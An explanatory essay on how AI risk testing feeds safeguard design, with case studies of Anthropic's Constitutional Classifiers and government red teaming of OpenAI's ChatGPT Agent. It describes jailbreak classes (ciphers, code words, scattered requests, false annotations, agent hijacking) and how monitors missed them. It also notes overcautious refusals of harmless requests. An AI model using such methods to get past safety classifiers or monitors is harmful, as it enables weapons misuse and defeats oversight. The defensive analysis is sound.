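# How AI risk assessment and safeguard development support each other

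## Risk assessment, safeguards and the argument for linking them

Risk assessment means finding out what harm an AI system could do or enable, and how likely that harm is. A safeguard is any technical measure meant to prevent such harm. Assessing risks and building safeguards take different skills, but people who test AI systems for dangerous failures now often help build safeguards too, on the theory that knowing how a defence fails helps them design a better one.

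Suppose a family asks a friend to check how easily a thief could get into their house. The friend tries every door and window and finds that the kitchen window opens from outside with a table knife. This check is risk assessment, and the lock the family then buys is a safeguard. If the friend comes back to try the new lock with the knife, that is also risk assessment, because the term includes testing safeguards. The friend knows something useful about the windows, but it is less clear that the friend should choose the locks or have the final say on whether they work.

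### The vocabulary

An evaluator is a person or organisation that tests AI systems, inside or outside the company that makes them. Much of the work is red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail, as an adversary would. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, traces the term to Cold War military simulations in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. The term spread from the military to computer security, and from there to AI developers. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to red-team eight large language models (the kind of model behind chatbots), mostly by typing prompts. CSET objected at the time that red teaming is only one phase of proper testing.

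A jailbreak is an input, normally entered by the user, that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so an attacker does not need a new one for each request. Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are models that act for a user through tools such as a browser or an email account. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the agent act against its user.

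One safeguard is refusal training, in which developers train models to decline harmful requests. Many developers also add a classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless. A false positive is a harmless request or conversation that a safeguard flags or blocks. False positives matter because a classifier could stop every attack by blocking everything, but it would then be useless.

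The UK government has run an AI Security Institute (AISI) since November 2023. AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* sorts the safeguards on company-hosted systems into four groups: model-level safeguards such as safety training, system-level safeguards such as real-time monitors, access safeguards that reserve less restricted or more advanced versions for vetted users, and maintenance safeguards that fix newly found vulnerabilities quickly. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can run and retrain it. Only the model-level safeguards remain on such a model, and users can train it to stop refusing requests.

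A few more terms concern how far to trust a test. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets, and a defence tested only against ready-made attacks has not had a hard test. A held-out test is kept from the people who build the safeguard, so that it measures more than how well the safeguard fits known failures. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This may change how the model behaves, which would make good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it.

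Finally, a patch stops one known attack, while a redesign removes the weakness that a class of attacks relies on. In the house example, adding a lock to the kitchen window is a patch, and replacing every window of that make is a redesign.

### Both jobs under one roof

AISI is the clearest example of an institution deliberately combining risk assessment with safeguard development. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* has parts headed "Risks Research" and "Solutions Research". The risks part covers six fields, from cyber misuse to the ways AI might manipulate people, plus the science of measurement. The solutions part includes the Safeguard Analysis team, which works to understand, evaluate and improve the measures that stop misuse.

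The work of the two parts overlaps. The criminal misuse team, on the risks side, wrote a set of questions asking for help with crimes, reworded them to make a large dataset, ran them on a variety of models, and used a language model to grade each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI then tells developers where the gaps in their refusal training are. It concedes that the tests so far use only text and single questions, and measure only whether the model complies. The safeguards team, on the solutions side, spends much of its effort on attacks, some automated and some by in-house jailbreaking experts. It plans stronger attacks to test defences, "especially those that can be incorporated into defensive measures".

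The agenda is a statement of intentions. AISI's motive is its belief that the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone can do to contain them is growing fast. That is a reason to want more people building safeguards, but it does not show that people who are good at attacking will be good at building safeguards.

### Schneier, Ranum and an old quarrel

Cryptographers and security engineers argued about this long before AI companies did. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) addressed a memo in his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, to amateurs who wanted experts to look at the ciphers they had invented. He pointed out that anyone can design a cipher that they can't break themselves. A designer's failure to break their own cipher is therefore no evidence that it is secure until you know how good they are at breaking ciphers. Schneier advised the amateurs, "If you want to design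 algorithms, start by breaking the ones out there."

His example was Twofish, a cipher his team had entered in the competition for a new encryption standard. He said that anyone could have designed something like it, and that its strength lay in the more than 1,000 hours his team spent analyzing it, which included breaking simplified versions and studying modifications. He thought they could not have done that analysis, or had any confidence in it, without first breaking many other designs.

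Marcus Ranum, who had written a firewall product in the 1990s, took close to the opposite view in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). The third idea on his list was "penetrate and patch", the routine of attacking your own system, fixing the hole you find, and looking for another. He argued that this toughens a system by trial and error but leaves the design as bad as it was. If it worked, he wrote, "we would have run out of security bugs in Internet Explorer by now", but by his count two or three a month had turned up for ten years. He contrasted this with a few programs, such as the mail servers Postfix and Qmail, that had been built in compartments with separate permissions and had very few bugs.

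He also rejected the idea of learning by breaking, though he did not mention Schneier. He wrote that someone who learns to hack is learning tricks that stop working once everybody has patched the hole, and would do better to learn how to design secure systems.

Schneier and Ranum disagree less than it seems, since Schneier evidently thinks as little of penetrate and patch as Ranum does. Schneier's memo includes a story about an amateur who worked this way, changing something in his cipher and bringing it back each time a cryptographer broke it. Eventually the cryptographer put three envelopes on the table, each with a different attack inside, and told the amateur to read one and not to return until he had discovered the other two.

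People still disagree about whether knowledge of attacks stays useful. Ranum is surely right that knowledge of one hole in one version of one program loses its value, but an understanding of how mail servers fail lasts. The compartments in Postfix only make sense to somebody who expects an attacker to get into part of it, and that expectation comes from having seen such failures.

Ranum's preferred solution also works poorly for AI. He wanted defenders to list what they allow and block everything else, because his own computer ran about 30 legitimate programs while antivirus software was trying to keep track of more than 75,000 viruses. But people can ask a general-purpose AI system for too many legitimate things to list. Its defenders therefore have to rely, at least in part, on recognising bad requests, which is the approach Ranum thought hopeless, and for that they need people who know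 what bad requests look like.

Security people kept arguing about it. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008), a reply to Ranum, defended the routine as essential. Schneier (2007), in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, argued more narrowly that paying someone to attack your system makes sense if you are going to fix what they find, or if you need a frightening report to get funding from your boss. All of them argued from experience. None of these pieces compares designers who had broken systems with designers who had not, which is the comparison one would want.

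### Five reasons

For AI systems, there are five reasons to think that finding failures might help to build defences, and they are not equally strong.

Evaluators know what attackers try, while a designer working alone defends against the attacks he can imagine, which may be the wrong ones. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the company Scale AI, notes that models trained to withstand a single hostile message remained highly vulnerable to attacks spread over a whole conversation. AISI collects real strategies by studying how people of different backgrounds jailbreak models and by running contests in which members of the public try to hijack AI agents. This evidence is limited because testers are only stand-ins for attackers. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed six exercises,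 found that some testers with limited time kept probing the same area because harmful outputs came easily there.

Developers can also reuse successful attacks as tests. Rerunning them after each fix quickly shows whether the fix works and whether it has reopened an old vulnerability. But the resulting safeguard may stop only those attacks. To avoid this, AISI includes held-out tasks in its own checks of new models before release, although it has also published AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, for anyone to use.

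Findings from risk assessments can serve as training data for safeguards. One of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, at the AI company Anthropic, ended with the publication of 38,961 attacks for use in testing other models. Such a collection can also train a classifier, but it needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones. A model trained only on attacks is liable to refuse anything that resembles one, and Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which overcautious models would not tell people how to buy a can of Coke. AISI's cyber team accordingly works on datasets that label prompts as harmful or harmless on balance.

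Evaluators also learn which kinds of defence have failed, which is the reason closest to Schneier's and probably the best of the five. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, observe that over a decade of research on adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier misreads them, has made little progress in making classifiers robust. Anyone who knows that history will hesitate to build a safeguard that depends on a model never making a mistake. Sinha and colleagues recommend putting several layers of defence around the model, so that it does not need to be perfectly secure. But as Wang and colleagues note, if a model's own refusals and an external classifier miss the same harms, combining them may bring no benefit, and the only way to find out is to attack each separately.

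The remaining reason for linking the two is that problems can be fixed sooner after they are found, a benefit that is more administrative than intellectual. All six exercises in the 2024 review found harmful or risky behaviour. None led to a decision to withhold the model, and the companies often gave so little detail about their remedies that outsiders could hardly tell whether they had dealt with the problem. An evaluator who can propose a fix when reporting a flaw, and attack the repaired version soon afterwards, helps turn findings into fixes. This benefit also has the most obvious drawback, because someone who helped design a safeguard has a stake in its passing the test, which is the argument for keeping testers separate from builders.

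### A hundred flaws

A simple model can illustrate how much protection finding and fixing flaws provides. A system has 100 flaws, all equally easy to find, and its defenders have fixed some of them. An attacker finds five of the original 100 at random and gets in if at least one of those five is still unfixed.

Say the defenders have fixed 60. The attacker fails only if all five finds are among those 60. The chance that one find is already useless is 60 in 100, the chance that the next is useless too is 59 in 99, and so on:

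$$\frac{60}{100}\times\frac{59}{99}\times\frac{58}{98}\times\frac{57}{97}\times\frac{56}{96}\approx 0.07$$

So the attacker has a working flaw about 93% of the time. With 95 flaws fixed, the same calculation starts at 95 in 100 and gives about 0.77, so the attacker has one about 23% of the time.

| Flaws fixed, out of 100 | Chance that the attacker has a working flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 93% |
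| 80 | 68% |
| 90 | 42% |
| 95 | 23% |
| 99 | 5% |

Sixty repairs take a lot of work but add only seven percentage points of protection. Nearly all of the protection comes from the later repairs, which are the hardest to reach. If testers also find flaws at random, they keep rediscovering old ones, so they need about 91 finds on average to identify 60 different flaws and about 290 to identify 95.

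Now suppose that 80 of the 100 flaws come from a single underlying weakness. A redesign that removes the weakness removes all 80, including the ones nobody had found. Testers then need only about 26 more finds, on average, to turn up 15 of the remaining 20, which leaves five flaws. Patching alone took 290 finds to reach that point. The difference illustrates Ranum's complaint. It is also a reason to involve red teamers, since somebody has to notice that the 80 flaws have a common cause, and a collection of individual findings is a good place to notice it.

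Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, had made much the same argument in 2001 on a larger scale. He imagined a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing, on average, to find. A lone attacker who puts in 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A government defender with 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, and so has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (The paper prints 100,000 and 10%, but its own figures for the hours give a tenth of that, and the argument holds either way.) One solution Anderson considered was to fix many bugs at once, for example with a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program a computer can run) that eliminates a common type of error. Another was to make the critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it.

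For AI, however, a redesign may not be possible. Sinha and colleagues say that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. When there is no fix, defenders patch what they can and add layers of defense to make attacks harder. The table is a reasonable guide to how far patching alone will get them.

These calculations assume that testers and attackers search independently. The results change greatly if they tend to find the same flaws, a tendency researchers have tried to measure for ordinary software. Suppose 40 of the 100 flaws are easy to find and 60 are hard, and the defenders' 60 repairs cover all 40 easy flaws and 20 of the hard ones. An attacker who finds five easy flaws can use none of them, whereas the random attacker had a 93% chance of finding at least one that still worked. But if one of the five is a hard flaw, the chance that at least one works rises to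 67%, and with two hard flaws it is 89%.

Overlap therefore protects a system mainly against attackers who search the way its testers do. If testers concentrate on the easy areas, as some did in the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, they may well stop casual attackers who try the same areas. An attacker who knows what the testers have covered will look elsewhere, and even 93% is too low against that attacker.

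## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic puts around some of its Claude models to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the first version in early 2025 and a rebuilt version a year later. It published test results for both, so outsiders can see what the testers found and how the designers responded.

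When the project began, attackers were well ahead. Davies (2025), in *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk he gave as head of AISI's safeguards team, recalled that in 2024 it was much easier to get harmful information out of a model than to prevent it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks in particular, which work on every question and so amount to removing the safeguards. They reasoned that making a weapon takes many steps and that a novice who can't check the answers needs reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them, so a jailbreak that extracts only one answer does little for that person.

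### From written rules to filters

The work starts with a constitution, here meaning a plain-language list of the kinds of content the filters should block or allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the harmful list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues call the harmless list essential for limiting false positives.

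Anthropic's researchers then turn the rules into training data. They prompt a helpful-only model, which is trained to help but not to refuse, to write questions across the categories and then harmful and harmless answers. To get more examples, they translate and paraphrase these and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give the model descriptions of jailbreaking techniques and ask it to invent new attacks. They add ordinary harmless questions from contractors. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and generate the data again instead of collecting examples by hand.

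With this data they train two classifiers. The input classifier checks the user's whole prompt. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is still writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and cuts the answer off if a score passes a set threshold. The score estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. After $t$ tokens it is

$$p_t=\max_{\tau\le t}\,\sigma(z_\tau)$$

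where $z_\tau$ is the classifier's raw output at token $\tau$ and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the formula takes the highest value so far, the score can never fall. That matches the filter's use, since the user sees nothing more after a cut-off and no later sentence can clear the answer. Training on the maximum alone proved unstable, so Sharma and colleagues start with the separate score for each token and shift to the maximum gradually.

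The output classifier doesn't have access to the question, so an answer in a code that the user and the model have agreed on may look innocent. Sharma and colleagues knew this and relied on the input classifier, which they trained to block prompts that try to set up a code.

### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in two different ways, and the results are easy to run together.

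Human red teamers attacked the first system, a prototype. The team invited 405 of 800 applicants through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (payments for finding flaws), and estimates that 183 actively participated. The team told participants how the system worked and gave them ten questions about weapons. Anyone who found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten could earn up to $15,000. A language model listed the key details in an unguarded model's answers and graded each answer the red teamers obtained against that list. An answer counted if its score was at least half the unguarded model's average.

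The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

That result was strong, but the prototype was too restrictive to use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Many of the best reports also exploited the grading more than they defeated the filters, either by rewording a question until it was nearly innocent or by producing very long answers that earned points through length. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a software bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

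For the second version, the team wrote a much longer harmless list, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. This time the team tested them automatically. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the team generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, and 86% of them succeeded against a Claude model with only its own safety training. With the classifiers in place, 4.4% succeeded. The team had trained the classifiers on known jailbreak styles, so it also built a held-out set of 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the training data.

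Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, few enough to be due to chance, though Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise for chemistry questions. Computing costs rose by 23.7%.

The usable version had therefore faced only automated attacks, because the thousands of hours of human attacks had been on the unusable one. A public demo in February 2025 partly closed that gap. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Their methods included ciphers, role play, code words and prompt injection. The demo was easier for attackers than real life, because they got immediate feedback from an automatic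 grader on whether an answer was good enough and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. Suppose a process has $N$ steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the best rate any red teamer in the bounty achieved. The chance of getting detailed answers for every step is then $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. (Their own calculation also counts partial answers.) The weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because a trick that works on one will probably work on the next.

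### What the government testers found

During 2025, two government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked successive versions of the classifiers with much more access than the public has. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five kinds of weakness they found before and after release, and the company responded to them in different ways.

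Anthropic fixed some of the specific weaknesses that testers found. The testers got text past the early classifiers entirely by adding false annotations to it, a form of prompt injection, and Anthropic patched this. They also disguised requests with ciphers and swapped characters, and Anthropic improved its detection. It now claims to recognise disguised content whatever the encoding, though it gives no test results for that. When the testers split harmful text into harmless-looking pieces inside a longer text, Anthropic made targeted changes to its filters. The testers also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it was effective and universal. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it was using that jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

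The remaining finding was a universal jailbreak that encoded the whole harmful interaction so that standard detection missed it. Anthropic restructured the architecture to address the underlying weakness rather than "simply patching this individual exploit".

Anthropic does not say why this jailbreak called for a redesign when the others didn't. One possible reason is that more training can correct a classifier that has learned to trust a certain kind of note, but helps less if the problem is the information each classifier receives. Anthropic does not describe the new architecture in the post either, but in its next paper on the classifiers it replaces the separate input and output checks with a joint one and thanks AISI and CAISI for red teaming. The joint check is the most likely candidate for the redesign.

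This is also the company's own account of how useful its testers were. NIST (2025), the US agency that houses CAISI, repeats that the testing led to concrete security improvements, but it cites the company's posts as evidence, so its statement isn't independent confirmation.

### How far a patch reaches

A patch's value depends on how many other attacks it stops. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), including three people who worked on the classifiers, had measured this a year earlier in *Rapid Response*. The paper proposed that developers stop seeking a perfect defence and instead learn to block new jailbreaks quickly after seeing a few examples.

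The researchers tested six known jailbreak strategies against three language models, each behind an input filter. They gave the defence one successful example of each strategy. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate the example with different harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. They tried five ways of using the imitations, and retraining the filter on them together with harmless queries worked best.

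After the defence had seen one example of each attack strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6%. The success rate of variants it had not seen, such as the same trick with a different encoding or an extra instruction, fell by 93.6%. Variants therefore kept about 6.4% of their former success rate, sixteen times the share that plain repeats kept (about 0.4%). The filter's refusals of harmless queries barely increased.

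Most of this improvement came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the bare examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. Another defence, which generated text patterns to match against prompts, did well on the kind of attack it had seen but, as one would expect, much worse on the variants.

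The result has a major limitation, though. Peng and colleagues fixed the variants in advance, so the experiment did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the filter was retrained. They warn that such an attacker might design around the method. They also assume that the developer can spot a successful jailbreak afterwards, and they doubt that rapid response is enough where a single answer could do great harm.

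Rapid response remains useful as one layer of defence among several. Davies thought it was probably too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever, and more tractable to find and fix each one. Sharma and colleagues list rapid response among the extra defences that their classifiers need. But they had also tried a closely related and very common method, training the guarded model itself on successful attacks, and found that the training did not generalise reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. Partly for this reason, they turned to separate classifiers.

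The classifiers' record is also less encouraging than the 93.6% figure. Disguised text was among the winning methods in the February 2025 demo, and it appeared again in the government testers' findings and in Anthropic's 2026 paper. Anthropic kept changing the classifiers over that time, so this doesn't prove that any one patch failed, but it suggests that attacks work better when the attacker can choose the next variant than when researchers write the variants beforehand. The government testers' step-by-step program also supports this, since it is roughly proliferation carried out by the attacker.

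### The 2026 redesign

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) sort the attacks that still got through into two classes. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless text and have the model put them together. They get past the input classifier because the request appears in the input only as fragments. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, for example by using innocent names for chemicals. They get past the output classifier because it lacks the information needed to decode the answer. An attacker can combine the two methods so that neither classifier detects the attack.

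Both kinds of attack make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, one such attack lowered a Claude model's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the difference between the two results suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

Cunningham and colleagues counter both classes of attack with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the prompt. A scattered request usually becomes visible once the model starts assembling it, and a code word stands out when its key is in the same text. The exchange classifier needed no special training, because they used their ordinary input classifier and let it see the answer as well. The change is a redesign because both classes of attack had relied on the same blind spot.

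It also used 50% more compute than the first generation, and the other changes are meant to reduce compute, not to stop a particular attack. One is to have a small classifier check everything and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because it only passes conversations on and doesn't refuse them.

The other change replaces the cheap first stage with something cheaper still. While a model writes, each of its layers produces a set of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up:

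$$p_t=\sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t+b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, and $W$ and $b$ are learned in training. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

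Training a probe to work in mid-sentence takes care because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange is therefore labeled "harmful", and the probe would learn to score ordinary openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most weight to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word does not trigger the filter.

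The probe helps with security as well as cost. The mistakes of the probe and a separate classifier overlap less than those of two separate classifiers, so combining the probe with a classifier catches more. Wang and colleagues set this condition for layered defences, and it was checked here. The final system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to the separate classifier, and then decides using a nearly equal blend of the two scores.

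Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their own rebuild of the first-generation system. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk flaw if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Red-team queries | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
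|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running a large Claude model, down from 23.7% for the first generation.

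The rebuilt first-generation system refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the final system's rate of 0.05% is about a third lower. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Anthropic advertises a drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% was the uncertain increase in refusals measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

The security figures are based on very few flaws. If the first generation's rate still applied, we would expect about four high-risk flaws in 226,000 queries, and there would be two or fewer by chance about 21% of the time. At the same rate, the final system would have one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight flaws in 993,000 queries, which is better evidence that something improved. However, the systems guarded different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the bounty along the way by replacing four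 of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and letting participants see sample questions.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, nobody found a jailbreak that made the final system answer all eight questions at the half-detail standard. People put more than twice as much effort into the 2025 demo, where the universal jailbreak appeared only near the end. Bounty hunters may also miss jailbreaks that other attackers would find. None of them found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

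Anthropic announced the final system in January 2026 and reported that no red teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, and advised developers to monitor patterns across traffic as well as single exchanges.

### From testing to design

Knowledge of attacks shaped the design in several ways, some before any government tester was involved. Sharma and colleagues first tried classifiers that ran on written instructions alone and had outside groups attack them. They then chose trained classifiers, partly because they could remove weaknesses through training. Two members of the team, Euan Ong and Meg Tong, built a library of jailbreak techniques for enlarging the training data and testing the trained classifiers. Ong also led the analysis of the human red teaming. Their work is the closest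 this case comes to Schneier's example of a cipher designer who starts by breaking ciphers.

Using one library for both jobs is risky, so the team needed its held-out set. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probes on a stricter test set of about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose material had never gone into the training data. They also recommend regular human red teaming, because a team that relies on synthetic tests alone can end up fitting its defence to a limited set of cases.

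The most valuable lesson to carry over was probably that ciphers, code words and scattered requests all worked because the classifiers checked the question and answer separately. Anthropic at first treated several of these attacks as separate problems. The designers had known from the start that the output classifier could not see the question, but the common cause became clear only after a collection of attacks had succeeded.

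Outside testers could not have built these classifiers. The training data came from a helpful-only model that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public, and a probe needs access to the guarded model's activations while the model runs. Nobody outside the company could have known that the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, or chosen how many refusals and how much extra computation to accept in exchange for fewer jailbreaks. Red teamers could come across the effects of the bug that leaked 128 tokens, but only Anthropic could trace the cause, because the bug was in its own software. AISI's advice to monitor patterns across traffic also depends on the developer, which has the traffic records.

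## Government testing of OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI let the same two government bodies test its safeguards in 2025, and it has described how their findings led to fixes. The tests covered ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, which uses a browser and other tools to carry out tasks for its user, and GPT-5, a model released three weeks later. AISI looked for jailbreaks that would bypass OpenAI's safeguards against biological weapons, while CAISI looked for ways to turn the agent against its own user.

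Most of the detail comes from OpenAI's blog post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirm that the agencies did the work but don't give the specifics. Davies (2025) said in a December talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that his team had found and reported attacks on both products and worked with OpenAI to fix them. OpenAI is the only source for the number of reports, the success rate of CAISI's attack and the speed of the repairs.

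### The safeguards on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI had no definite evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as if it could. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which OpenAI released with the product to report on its risks and tests, describes the protections. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give no detailed, practical help on topics that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

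Two more models check the conversation as it happens. A fast classifier picks out content about biology and passes it to a slower monitor, which reasons about whether it falls into a forbidden category and can block it. They scan the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI also reviews conversations to find and ban users who seem to be working on a biological threat.

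OpenAI used the same arrangement for GPT-5, so repairs made for one product could protect the other.

### What AISI could see

OpenAI gave AISI five kinds of access that ordinary users don't have.

AISI could attack prototypes of the safeguards before release, when a flaw harms nobody and the developer can still change the design. In its first rounds of testing, it attacked o3, an older OpenAI model, protected by an earlier version of the safeguards. The attacks it found also worked later on early versions of ChatGPT Agent.

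It also had "helpful-only" models, from which OpenAI had removed certain guardrails. Because these models answer harmful questions instead of refusing, the tester can see whether the monitor stops the answers. A refusal would give the monitor nothing harmful to catch. The tester can also compare a jailbroken answer with one from a helpful-only model, as Anthropic did when it graded its red teamers.

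The testers knew exactly what OpenAI prohibited because they had its internal policy on biological misuse. Without the policy, a tester can easily report as a failure something the company means to allow. Knowing the policy also helps an attacker, who can ask for things it only just allows. In a separate exercise, 16 red teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety sent OpenAI 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded its risk thresholds. OpenAI says that for each of those 16 submissions, it either patched the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

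AISI could read the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before reaching a verdict. AISI could therefore see which detail led the monitor to flag an attack and change that detail in the next attempt, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether an answer got through.

During the tests, OpenAI switched off some protections so that AISI could attack one layer at a time. Testing layers separately can show whether they miss the same harms. OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts, because it would presumably have banned the testers.

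OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of these advantages and would find some of the failures much harder to discover. But the access is needed only to discover a jailbreak, and once someone has a working one, anyone can use it. The access helps testers find flaws faster, which is what a developer wants from them, but it makes the time they take a poor guide to how long a criminal would need.

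### From report to repair

The work began in May 2025 and ran through both releases. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two sides, including OpenAI's technical staff, met about once a week, and OpenAI used the results of each round of tests to build special configurations for the next. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in this period.

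OpenAI sorts its responses into three kinds, one of which is engineering changes to the product. These changes fixed configuration faults that let harmful material get in or out without moderation. Training the monitor further would not have helped, because the monitor never received the material. AISI found the faults by testing the whole product from end to end, and OpenAI singles out that part of the work as especially useful. Closing an unguarded route stops every attack that uses it, however the attacker words the request.

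Other responses corrected how OpenAI's systems enforced its policy. OpenAI gives no example, but its wording suggests that in some cases the written rule was right and the software misapplied it.

OpenAI's remaining responses were to train the classifiers further. It improved its monitors using a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found, some by hand and some with automated attacks, and measured the monitors against the same set. OpenAI doesn't mention a held-out set.

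OpenAI's published test of the reasoning monitor also included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, along with borderline questions labelled by biologists. The monitor caught about 84% of the content it should have caught, and about 65% of what it flagged deserved a flag. OpenAI chose hard examples, so these rates do not describe ordinary traffic. It says it accepted more false positives so that the monitor would miss less.

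When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, it reported that four rounds of testing and patching with AISI had found seven universal attacks and that it had patched all seven. OpenAI had not yet given AISI the updated system for further testing, so nobody outside the company had confirmed that the patches worked.

AISI's main role was to find the failures, help OpenAI's engineers understand them, and test what the engineers built. It's hard to tell from OpenAI's account how often AISI suggested specific repairs.

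### CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent

CAISI had spent more than a year measuring what OpenAI's models could do in fields such as cybersecurity when, in July 2025, it began looking for security holes in ChatGPT Agent. The team used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version.

The team found two new flaws in the software. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections.

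Then the team combined them with agent hijacking, in which a prompt injection takes over what the agent does. According to OpenAI, the combined attack got past the protections about 50% of the time, but it doesn't say how many attempts that figure covers. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the flaws. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

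A tester skilled in only software security or only AI red teaming would probably have missed this. A software security specialist might have dismissed both flaws as harmless, as CAISI did at first. An AI red teamer might have hijacked the agent without knowing that this made a more serious attack possible. CAISI had people who knew both subjects, and its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* had already covered how to test for this kind of attack. The case also shows the risk of rating flaws one at a time, since two separate teams could each have reported a minor flaw without connecting the two.

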